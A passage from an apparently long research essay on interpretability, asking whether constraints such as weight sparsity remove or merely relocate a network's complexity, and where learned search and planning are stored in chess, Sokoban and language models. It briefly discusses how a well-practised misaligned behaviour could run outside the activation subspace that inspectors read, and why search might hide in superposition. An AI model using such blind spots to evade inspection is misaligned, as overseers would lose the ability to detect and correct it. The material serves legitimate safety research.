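The constrained layer then looks sparser, but the layer that reads it now has to separate A from B. Noise also causes more errors, because the closest values are 0.4 apart instead of 1.

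The recurrent networks support the general idea. A state of 64 numbers is too small to give each of nearly 300 combinations of token and position an independent direction, and networks of that size used magnitudes instead. Those with 1,024 numbers used subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues similarly explain the counting curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinct. A penalty that made directions scarce could plausibly have the same effect as a narrow layer.

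A small hidden state isn't enough to make a network encode tokens by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of size 64 that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks couldn't remove tokens one at a time, and they learned linear subspaces for pairs of tokens instead. They still solved the task perfectly, and the linear interventions succeeded 95% of the time. So the narrow networks could solve the task linearly, and whether they used magnitudes depended on whether the rest of the network could decode them.

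Two networks under an interpretability constraint also used nonlinear codes. The regression network trained with a locality penalty used pairs of neurons. Anthropic's one-layer model used a single neuron for both pronouns and the "m" in "diplomacy", which amounts to a small magnitude code. Neither case shows that the constraint caused the nonlinear code.

One could test this directly by training networks of the same size under increasingly strong penalties, matching their losses, and running the interventions from the recurrent networks on each one. If the linear interventions failed more often as the penalty grew while the magnitude interventions kept working, the penalty would have changed how the networks encode information. Replacing the linear probe with a general nonlinear one would not be enough to detect this, because such a probe recovered only 4% of the sequences from networks that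 repeated 97% of them correctly.

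## Can a constraint remove complexity instead of moving it?

Computation that leaves a constrained layer could continue in LayerNorm, in the attention heads, in neighbouring layers or in the sizes of activations. With so many places available, one might conclude that a constraint always moves complexity and never removes it. The argument goes like this:

1. Reaching a given loss takes some minimum amount of description.
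2. The constraint binds only part of the network.
3. Training restores the loss.
4. Therefore, whatever left the constrained part is now elsewhere in the network.

The amount of description is the number of bits needed to write a network down so that someone else could rebuild it. The description length of a function is the length of the shortest text from which someone could rebuild that function. Nobody can calculate it for a real network, because no general method can prove that a shorter text doesn't exist, but every successful compression sets an upper limit on it.

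### The distance from the minimum

The first premise is true because one of the descriptions that reach a given loss has to be the shortest. But the conclusion follows only if the ordinary network was already close to that minimum length. The minimum is the necessary complexity, and anything a trained network contains beyond it is accidental.

Suppose an ordinary network has 300 million bits in its MLP layers and 200 million elsewhere, and a constraint cuts the MLP layers to 60 million without raising the loss. If the minimum for that loss is 450 million bits, the rest of the network must now hold at least 390 million, which is 190 million more than before. If the minimum is 100 million, the rest doesn't have to grow at all, and the whole network may have shrunk from 500 million bits to 260 million. In general,

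growth elsewhere ≥ minimum − constrained part afterwards − rest beforehand

When the right-hand side is negative, the premises don't imply any relocation.

Ordinary networks have some accidental complexity. Bereska and colleagues' small network for modular addition used far fewer effective features once it stopped relying on memorised sums. Some apparent complexity also comes from the units researchers choose to analyse. Arora and colleagues made circuits about a hundred times smaller in an unmodified model by measuring its neurons at a different point.

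### Connections that no circuit needs

Interference weights, which arise when directions overlap, are probably the best-measured kind of accidental complexity. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them a central issue in describing a whole model. They had studied circuit graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) measures interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied the weight matrices together to get one number, called a virtual weight, for the direct effect of each unit on each other unit. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, all of which pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream.

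One test word is "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model should follow "IN" with "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight does little damage because other paths through the model outweigh it.

To find more such weights, the researchers estimated how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The effects spanned ten orders of magnitude with no gap between useful and useless weights, so any cutoff is partly a matter of judgement.

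By this count, most of the connections are accidental. But the remaining 30% of the 331 million is about 99 million, or 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers report more helpful virtual weights than original parameters even when they count only the strongest. They suspect that better units would give sparser connections.

Removing interference may therefore make the description longer. At 32 bits each, the original parameters take about 93 million bits. Just recording which 99 million virtual weights remain would take about 292 million bits if their positions follow no pattern. Like file compression, superposition makes the description shorter but harder to read. A constraint that prevents superposition could make a network more readable without bringing its description any closer to the minimum length.

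### When the constraint covers every weight

The second premise fails for some constraints. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the sparsity limit applies to all weights, biases and embeddings except the table of token pairs, which is easy to read. This leaves no large dense matrix that could hold a tangled computation.

As the weights became sparser, the residual stream also became sparser, as measured by kurtosis. If the displaced features were moving into the activations, one would expect the stream to become less sparse.

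Gao and colleagues also measured how much the task loss rose when they forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, the loss generally rose less in larger networks. With the total size fixed, it rose more in networks with fewer nonzero weights, although their circuits were smaller. A network with fewer connections may therefore carry more information in the strength of each activation, which a count of connections doesn't measure. That would mean some complexity had moved rather than disappeared, but the results are very noisy. Smaller circuits could also produce the same pattern because they have fewer nodes over which rounding errors can average out.

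### The length of a wiring diagram

A sparse network has fewer numbers to store, but its description also has to specify where they go. If K of N possible weights are nonzero, the number of possible arrangements is N!/(K!(N − K)!). Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. When K is much smaller than N, this is approximately

K log₂(eN/K)

If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each surviving weight needs log₂(1,000e), or about 11.4 bits, before we store its value. A network with 10 million nonzero weights then needs 114 million bits for the wiring and, at 16 bits per value, 160 million for the values. Each doubling of the network's width adds about two bits per surviving weight, because N quadruples. (The count is slightly too high, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the wiring diagram without changing the function.)

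A sparse network with 16-bit values has a shorter description than a dense one only if its nonzero weights number less than 58% of the dense network's weights (16/(16 + 11.4)). With 8-bit values, the limit is 41%.

The compute figures allow a rough guess at which side of this line the OpenAI models fall. These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, and chips mostly process them as if they were dense. If computation is proportional to the total number of weights, a sparse model would have 100 to 1,000 times as many weights in total. With one in 1,000 nonzero, it would have 10% to 100% as many nonzero weights as the dense model has weights, so its description could be shorter or longer. The guess is cruder still because inefficient training explains part of the extra computation.

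Anyone who reads the network reads its connections, so the wiring doesn't hide computation outside the readable part. The constraint has turned information that was in a dense block of numbers into a list of connections. A person can look up and test each entry, such as "this neuron reads the quote-type channel", on its own.

Length and legibility are different properties. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can use it because each entry makes sense without the others. The rules of a cryptographic hash function fit on about a page, but nobody can predict its output for a new input without working through every step.

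Even if every connection were readable, reading 10 million of them at one minute each would take one person about 83 working years, though a team or an automated system could divide the work. The work of reading a tangled dense matrix can't be divided this way, because the meaning of each number depends on the others. Weight-sparse models are only partly readable one connection at a time, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable rule for just 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in the OpenAI model.

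### When the loss comes back

Training doesn't always restore the loss. The SoLU models recovered only after the researchers added a LayerNorm, and the weight-sparse models recover only if they are much larger.

Equal loss can also hide missing abilities, and the problem may be worse in larger models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its predictions less than destroying 95% of GPT-2's, because GPT-4's remaining 5% could still get many of the most common cases roughly right. Suppose a network has 10,000 specialised circuits, each of which lowers the loss by 2, but only on one token in ten million. Deleting all of them raises the average loss by only 0.002.

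### The pessimists

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) make one of the two most direct cases against finding a simple account of a network. In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, they object to explaining each layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which give a short description of one layer's activations, from features of the model, which make the graph of the whole computation as simple as possible. They think methods such as sparse autoencoders will probably find features of the activations.

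Suppose a network's inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve. The curve appears in the activations even if the network never uses it, so a researcher may spend months describing a fact about the data instead of the network's computation. Or suppose ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one combination of their outputs, but the activations don't show which one.

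Another of their examples shows how a constraint on activations could lengthen the rest of a network. Suppose later layers need to know an object's colour and shape separately, and there are ten of each. A layer can represent them with 20 neurons, one per colour and one per shape, with two active at a time, or with 100 neurons, one per combination, with one active at a time.

| | One neuron per colour or shape | One neuron per combination |
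| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 20 | 100 |
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Connections needed to read out every colour and shape | 20 | 200 |

A penalty on active neurons favours the second design, which halves the number of active neurons but multiplies the wiring by ten. Chughtai and Bushnaq make this argument about sparse autoencoders, using an example with two colours and two shapes, but training a network under a similar penalty would favour the same kind of design.

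They concede that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title has "may" in it. One commenter replied that a method that finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red" has still found the right concepts, broken down differently. The answer was that the task is to choose the right breakdown, since the same defence would justify reading raw neurons, which also contain every feature in some combination.

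Their remedies are to use information from several layers or to split the weights into parts directly, so the argument counts more against constraining activations than against constraining weights. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* splits the weights, and requires that researchers can delete unneeded parts in any combination without changing the output. According to the paper, this should stop a method from dividing one feature into ever finer pieces, as sparse autoencoders do.

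Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. Compression loses the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules.

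They also cite disappointing results in interpretability research. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Their argument implies that a capable model needs enormous complexity, which would make relocation hard to avoid. If a constraint leaves one part of a model with a few simple circuits and the model still handles millions of unusual cases, the ability to handle them must be stored in another part. Gao and colleagues allow for something similar, writing that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

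### The case for building readable networks

A very long explanation can still be useful, because an inspector could consult it one piece at a time to answer a specific question, such as which connections feed the part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request. The kilobyte limit applies to what a person can hold in mind at once.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are removed. They take this as a reason to study patterns across the whole network, but it also suggests that the models have redundant parts and so are more complex than they need to be. This evidence is limited, because the removed layers may matter in the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

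Readable circuits also don't always lose the unusual cases. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to correctly predict the complete model's errors on unusual lists. But that circuit performs one simple task, which is far less to capture than a terabyte of special cases.

Most of the recorded failures involve networks that were already trained, so they aren't direct evidence against networks built to be readable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the record, noting that Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method in 2013 to find a leading image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences) led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These successes improved performance, so they don't show that anyone can make a whole network readable.

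The comparison with complex systems also has an answer in renormalisation, a set of techniques that physicists use to replace a detailed theory with a coarser one while tracking which details still matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points to these techniques and calls for interpretability methods that put a guaranteed limit on the influence of whatever they discard. Such methods would directly address the objection about unusual cases, but so far the proposal is a research agenda.

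Widening the sparse networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed both lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. This is the strongest experimental evidence that a constraint can do more than move complexity, since there would be no obvious reason for both to improve if that were all it did.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an OpenAI researcher writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of readable models, up to the capability of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones. They also propose training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking, which would avoid having to describe an entire frontier model.

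### An experiment for weight sparsity

An experiment could test the relocation argument for weight sparsity by varying how much of the network is sparse. Researchers would train one ordinary network, one in which only the MLP matrices are sparse, and one in which every matrix is sparse. They would then compress each part of each network, by deleting weights and rounding values, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount such as 0.01, and count the remaining bits. They would have to compress the ordinary network too, because otherwise its accidental complexity would make any constraint look like an improvement.

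With invented numbers, in millions of bits, the network with sparse MLP matrices might come out in either of these ways:

| Network | MLP layers | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sparse MLP layers, complexity removed | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Sparse MLP layers, complexity relocated | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The comparison would need to hold several things fixed:

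- **Loss.** It should match overall and on separate tasks, including rare ones.
- **Training text and its length.** Gao and colleagues found that training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.
- **Extra components.** Every network should have the same kind of normalisation, the same limit on active neurons and the same table of token pairs.
- **Search effort.** Gao and colleagues retuned their pruning method for each combination of model and task, with 256 trial runs each time. A network that gets less tuning will seem more complicated.
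- **Chance.** Each kind of network needs several training runs and several attempts at compression.

Width and computation can't stay fixed, so the researchers would report them as the cost of the constraint.

Counting bits wouldn't show whether the networks had become easier to understand. The total might stay at 100 million while the description changed from tangled numbers to a list of connections. To test whether the networks are easier to understand, people could study an explanation of each one, predict where the network will fail on new inputs, and check their predictions against the complete network.

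The explanation also has to be faithful, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori tested faithfulness by checking how many of a model's 20 most important nodes appeared in the circuit for a task. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed uninterpretable, and Drori suspected that they only kept the activations within their usual range. If so, a faithful explanation could treat them as constants.

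## Where a learned search procedure would be stored

Whether an interpretability constraint would expose a learned search procedure depends on where and in what form the network stores it. A search has at least five parts, and a network could store each of them differently.

Suppose White can win a chess position by giving up a knight. To find the win by searching, a network needs the current state (where the pieces stand) and candidate actions, such as moving the knight to g6. It also needs a model of consequences, which predicts that Black's pawn will take the knight and that White's rook can then give checkmate. It needs an evaluation that rates this outcome as a win, and a loop that compares the knight move with the alternatives and picks one.

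The form of each part should depend on how often the network uses it and how much the loss rises without it. These are rough expectations for a chess network and for a language model that handles every kind of text:

| Part | Chess network | General language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current state | Needed for every move | Needed often, but different in chess, scheduling and algebra |
| Candidate actions | Present in most positions, though any one move is rare | Present on few tokens |
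| Model of consequences | Used whenever the network looks ahead | A different one for each subject, each used rarely |
| Evaluation | A few numbers with a large effect on the loss | A few numbers that matter on few tokens |
| Comparison and selection | Used whenever there are several candidates | Used rarely, unless all subjects share one mechanism |

A network may store much of its model of what each action leads to in its weights, not its activations. In chess, for example, a rook moves in straight lines in every position, so the network can keep that rule in the weights and use activations only for the results of applying it. Counting features or active neurons would miss this part of the search.

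Where the search loop is stored depends on the architecture. A recurrent network can run the same weights several times before it answers. An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, so it must either store a copy of the loop's step in each of several layers or write out its intermediate results and continue on the next token.

### Two predictions and some reasons to doubt them

In the toy models of superposition, common and important features get their own dimensions, while rare ones share. If real networks do the same, a system that searches on nearly every input should store the search's variables in dedicated dimensions. A general model that searches on one token in a thousand should store them in superposition, as faint patterns across neurons used mostly for other things. An inspector would then probably find the search in a chess engine but miss it in a chatbot.

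The prediction for general models assumes that each subject has its own search. But a single mechanism for comparing two options could be used in chess, scheduling and algebra, and would then be active far more often than a mechanism used in only one of them. A chess network, on the other hand, might play most positions by rules of thumb and search only in the hard ones.

A more technical objection is that a search takes many steps, and interference could build up over them. Suppose each step copies a value of 0 or 1 to the next and adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rounding the final value to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If each step instead rounds the value it receives, small errors don't build up, and a step fails only when a single error pushes the value past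 one half, about once in 3.5 million steps.

Adler and Shavit's network for computing in superposition also removes errors at each step, so it can have any number of layers, whereas an earlier design works for only one. But the size of their network grows by a factor proportional to v2ᵛ, where v is the number of features present at once. The value of v2ᵛ is 8 for two features and 10,240 for ten. Other constructions might do better, but holding many candidates at once looks like a bigger obstacle to search in superposition than the number of steps.

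Rounding also doesn't help with scores, which have to take many values. If a network scores 100 candidates, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, the largest error is typically about 0.25. A candidate that is better than all the others by 0.2 would then lose more often than not. This is a reason to expect training to encode the evaluation more cleanly than the candidates, even in a general model.

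### Pressure to compress

Hubinger and colleagues argue that some training pressures favour search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on producing a network that itself does x bits of optimization in every situation, and use the rest to tune the network's behaviour directly. Each situation then receives

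(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is √x. With 10 situations, a network that does no search gets 1,000 bits in each, and the best amount of search adds only 2.5. With 1,000 situations, a network that does no search gets 10 bits in each, while one that training has devoted entirely to search gets 100. More varied environments therefore favour search in this model, though Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

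Their other argument is that a general method for solving mazes may have a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze, so training that prefers short descriptions could produce a maze solver even from a single maze. They name sparse connections and a network's limited size as sources of this preference. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it rewards working things out in advance.

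A constraint that limits a network's capacity could therefore encourage the very procedure that inspectors hope it will expose. How strongly it does so should depend on what the constraint makes scarce:

| Constraint | What becomes scarce | Likely effect on search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight sparsity | Connections | Favours short general methods, which may include search |
| Locality penalty | Long connections | Favours methods whose steps involve only neighbouring units |
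| Limit on active neurons | Activity on each input | Discourages holding many candidates at once |
| Expert routing | Computation per token, while storage stays cheap | Favours stored rules of thumb |

These entries are inferences from the argument, and no experiment has tested them. For transformers, the case for weight sparsity is weaker than it looks. A recurrent network can repeat a step nine times with one set of weights, but a transformer that repeats it in nine successive layers needs nine sets. If the step takes 1,000 connections, the recurrent network uses 1,000 and the transformer 9,000, so a sparsity limit penalises the loop as well as the memorised answers.

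A short description of a policy can be a few good rules of thumb instead of a search. A network that is too small can't hold a search. Hubinger and colleagues add that gradient descent may fail to find a search procedure if the procedure doesn't improve the loss until most of it is in place.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

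The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

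Copying the square where the third move would land, counting both players' moves, had an unusually large effect. In the knight example, this square is h4, where the rook gives checkmate. At layer 10, copying it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

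One attention head in layer 12 carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe modelled on this head predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

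The plan is stored in a partly dedicated place, because the architecture gives each square its own vector. The probe reads the future move along learned directions within that vector's 768 numbers. The experiments don't test whether these directions overlap with ones used for other information.

A constraint on MLP neurons would miss much of this mechanism. Leela has 24 attention heads per layer but only 1,024 neurons, about a third of the usual number for its size. Besides the head in layer 12, the researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Cutting the links that carried the third move's consequences through these heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Leela also has an extra network that reads the whole board and adjusts every attention score. Jenner and colleagues expect this network to make the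 attention patterns much harder to explain.

This is evidence of look-ahead but not yet of search, because the experiments follow one line of play and don't test whether Leela compares several. The puzzles are also unusual in that the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results are weaker in the rest. A later paper on the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How Leela looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

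An inspector who found only the look-ahead procedure might predict the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to distinguish a look-ahead that fails from one that works but is overridden. It attributes the forgetting to learned priors that override the look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

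The clearest case of dedicated storage is a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning (training by reward), without building in a simulator of the game. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one number per square of the board. The network runs the three layers three times before each move.

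The training set contained 900,000 levels. Storing a separate 50-move solution for each would take 90 million bits, at two bits per move, but the network's 1.29 million parameters hold only about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. The network therefore had to learn a more general method. This fits the argument from compression but doesn't show that the method is a search.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) trained linear probes to read planned moves from the network's activations and found that changing those activations changed its behaviour. The planning algorithm resembled a parallel search from both ends. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) used similar probes on harder levels. Its probe predicted the direction of each box's pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.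 Intervening through the probe changed the agent's move as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when counting success in any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels represent the plan. The results above would also fit a plan in linear directions spread over many channels. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent future movement. Erasing the memory these 59 channels carry from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the movement channels lowered it by 41.3%.

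Not all of the channels have a single clear role. Twenty track box pushes in only four directions, some for the near future and others for later moves. Another 29 combine two or more directions, and the researchers couldn't label 21 of the rest.

The network's model of consequences is stored in its weights. The connections between channels extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last steps, which lets an alternative emerge. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Using this account, the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, which let the network solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels.

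Whether this counts as a learned search is less clear. The 2024 study concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and choose the best. The researchers found no number that represented the value of a plan. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine.

The later account may explain why no separate score was found, because the strength of a path's activations seems to serve as both the plan and its score. Someone looking for separate units for candidates and scores would find only the candidates. The paths compete and the network discards some of them, so it does search under a looser definition.

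Storage in dedicated channels matches the prediction for a system that plans on nearly every input. But the network needs only a few kinds of variable and has 96 channels, so it may not have needed superposition anyway. The experiments don't show whether the variables have dedicated channels because they are used often or because there is enough room for them.

### One level of a tree per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a transformer that finds paths in trees. The input lists the tree's edges and names a goal. The network first collects the two ends of each edge at one token position. Attention heads in consecutive layers then climb the tree from the goal, one level per layer. A network with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so six layers would cover five.

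For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once. If that isn't enough, it uses a simple rule that checks whether the next nodes are dead ends.

The procedure is spread across the network's layers, with each step at a known layer and position. A constraint that made a single layer readable would expose only one step. A transcoder that skips intermediate steps could make the whole procedure look like a lookup.

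The network also avoids most of what makes search difficult. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so there are no choices to evaluate when climbing from the goal to the root. Searching from the root would have required comparing branches.

### Planned words in language models

General language models are the harder test, because planning is only a small part of what they do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from Anthropic, describes rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planned words appeared as sparse features, each with its own direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar experiment on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

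The method assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary. At each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer's vector, at the same position and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts and multiply the average by the unembedding. Pushing an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce together.

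Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned word had also affected the choice of the word before it.

The same directions carry intermediate results. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared near the top of Claude Opus 4.5's list at successively later layers. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers found the direction of the unspoken middle step without using the J-space, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, although that part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping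 the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space indirectly.

The plans here are stored in overlapping linear directions, since the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The prediction for general models implies this kind of storage. But the plans use a common format across many tasks, and MLP layers amplify their directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, which supports the objection that different kinds of reasoning share machinery.

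The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. A sparse autoencoder could therefore explain 90% of the variance and miss it completely.

Some evidence suggests that the J-space shows the result of a comparison more than the comparison itself. In one experiment, the model had to decide whether to repeat or change an earlier choice. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the J-space. Its capacity also seems small. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. A search over ten unrelated plans would probably have to consider them a few at a time or store some elsewhere.

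Well-practised computation can run outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed line widths, no character counts appeared among the active J-space directions, and changing the counts there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the count directly, it appeared, and changing it changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also run outside the J-space. If a model searched very often, its search might therefore have dedicated dimensions, as the toy model predicts, and still lie outside the part this method reads.

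Some of the loop could also be stored in the text the model writes. Suppressing the J-space damaged the model's answers to mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally.

### Testing a constrained planner

None of these networks was trained with an interpretability constraint, and a constraint could change where training puts the planning. The Sokoban network would be a good one to test, because researchers already know where its plans are stored and can measure its planning from its behavior. For example, giving it six extra computation steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%.

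Researchers could retrain the network under a constraint such as a limit on active channels, enlarge it until it solves as many levels as before, and repeat the erasure test. If the labelled channels no longer mattered but the extra thinking time still helped, the planning would have moved, and probes on the LSTM's other internal signals might show where. If the extra time stopped helping, the network would probably have replaced planning with rules of thumb.

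Researchers could use the same network to test the two predictions about storage by training several copies of it. Sokoban would make up all of the inputs for one copy, a tenth for another and a thousandth for a third, with other tasks making up the rest. If frequency determines storage, overlapping directions should replace the dedicated channels as Sokoban becomes rarer, even in copies that still solve the levels.
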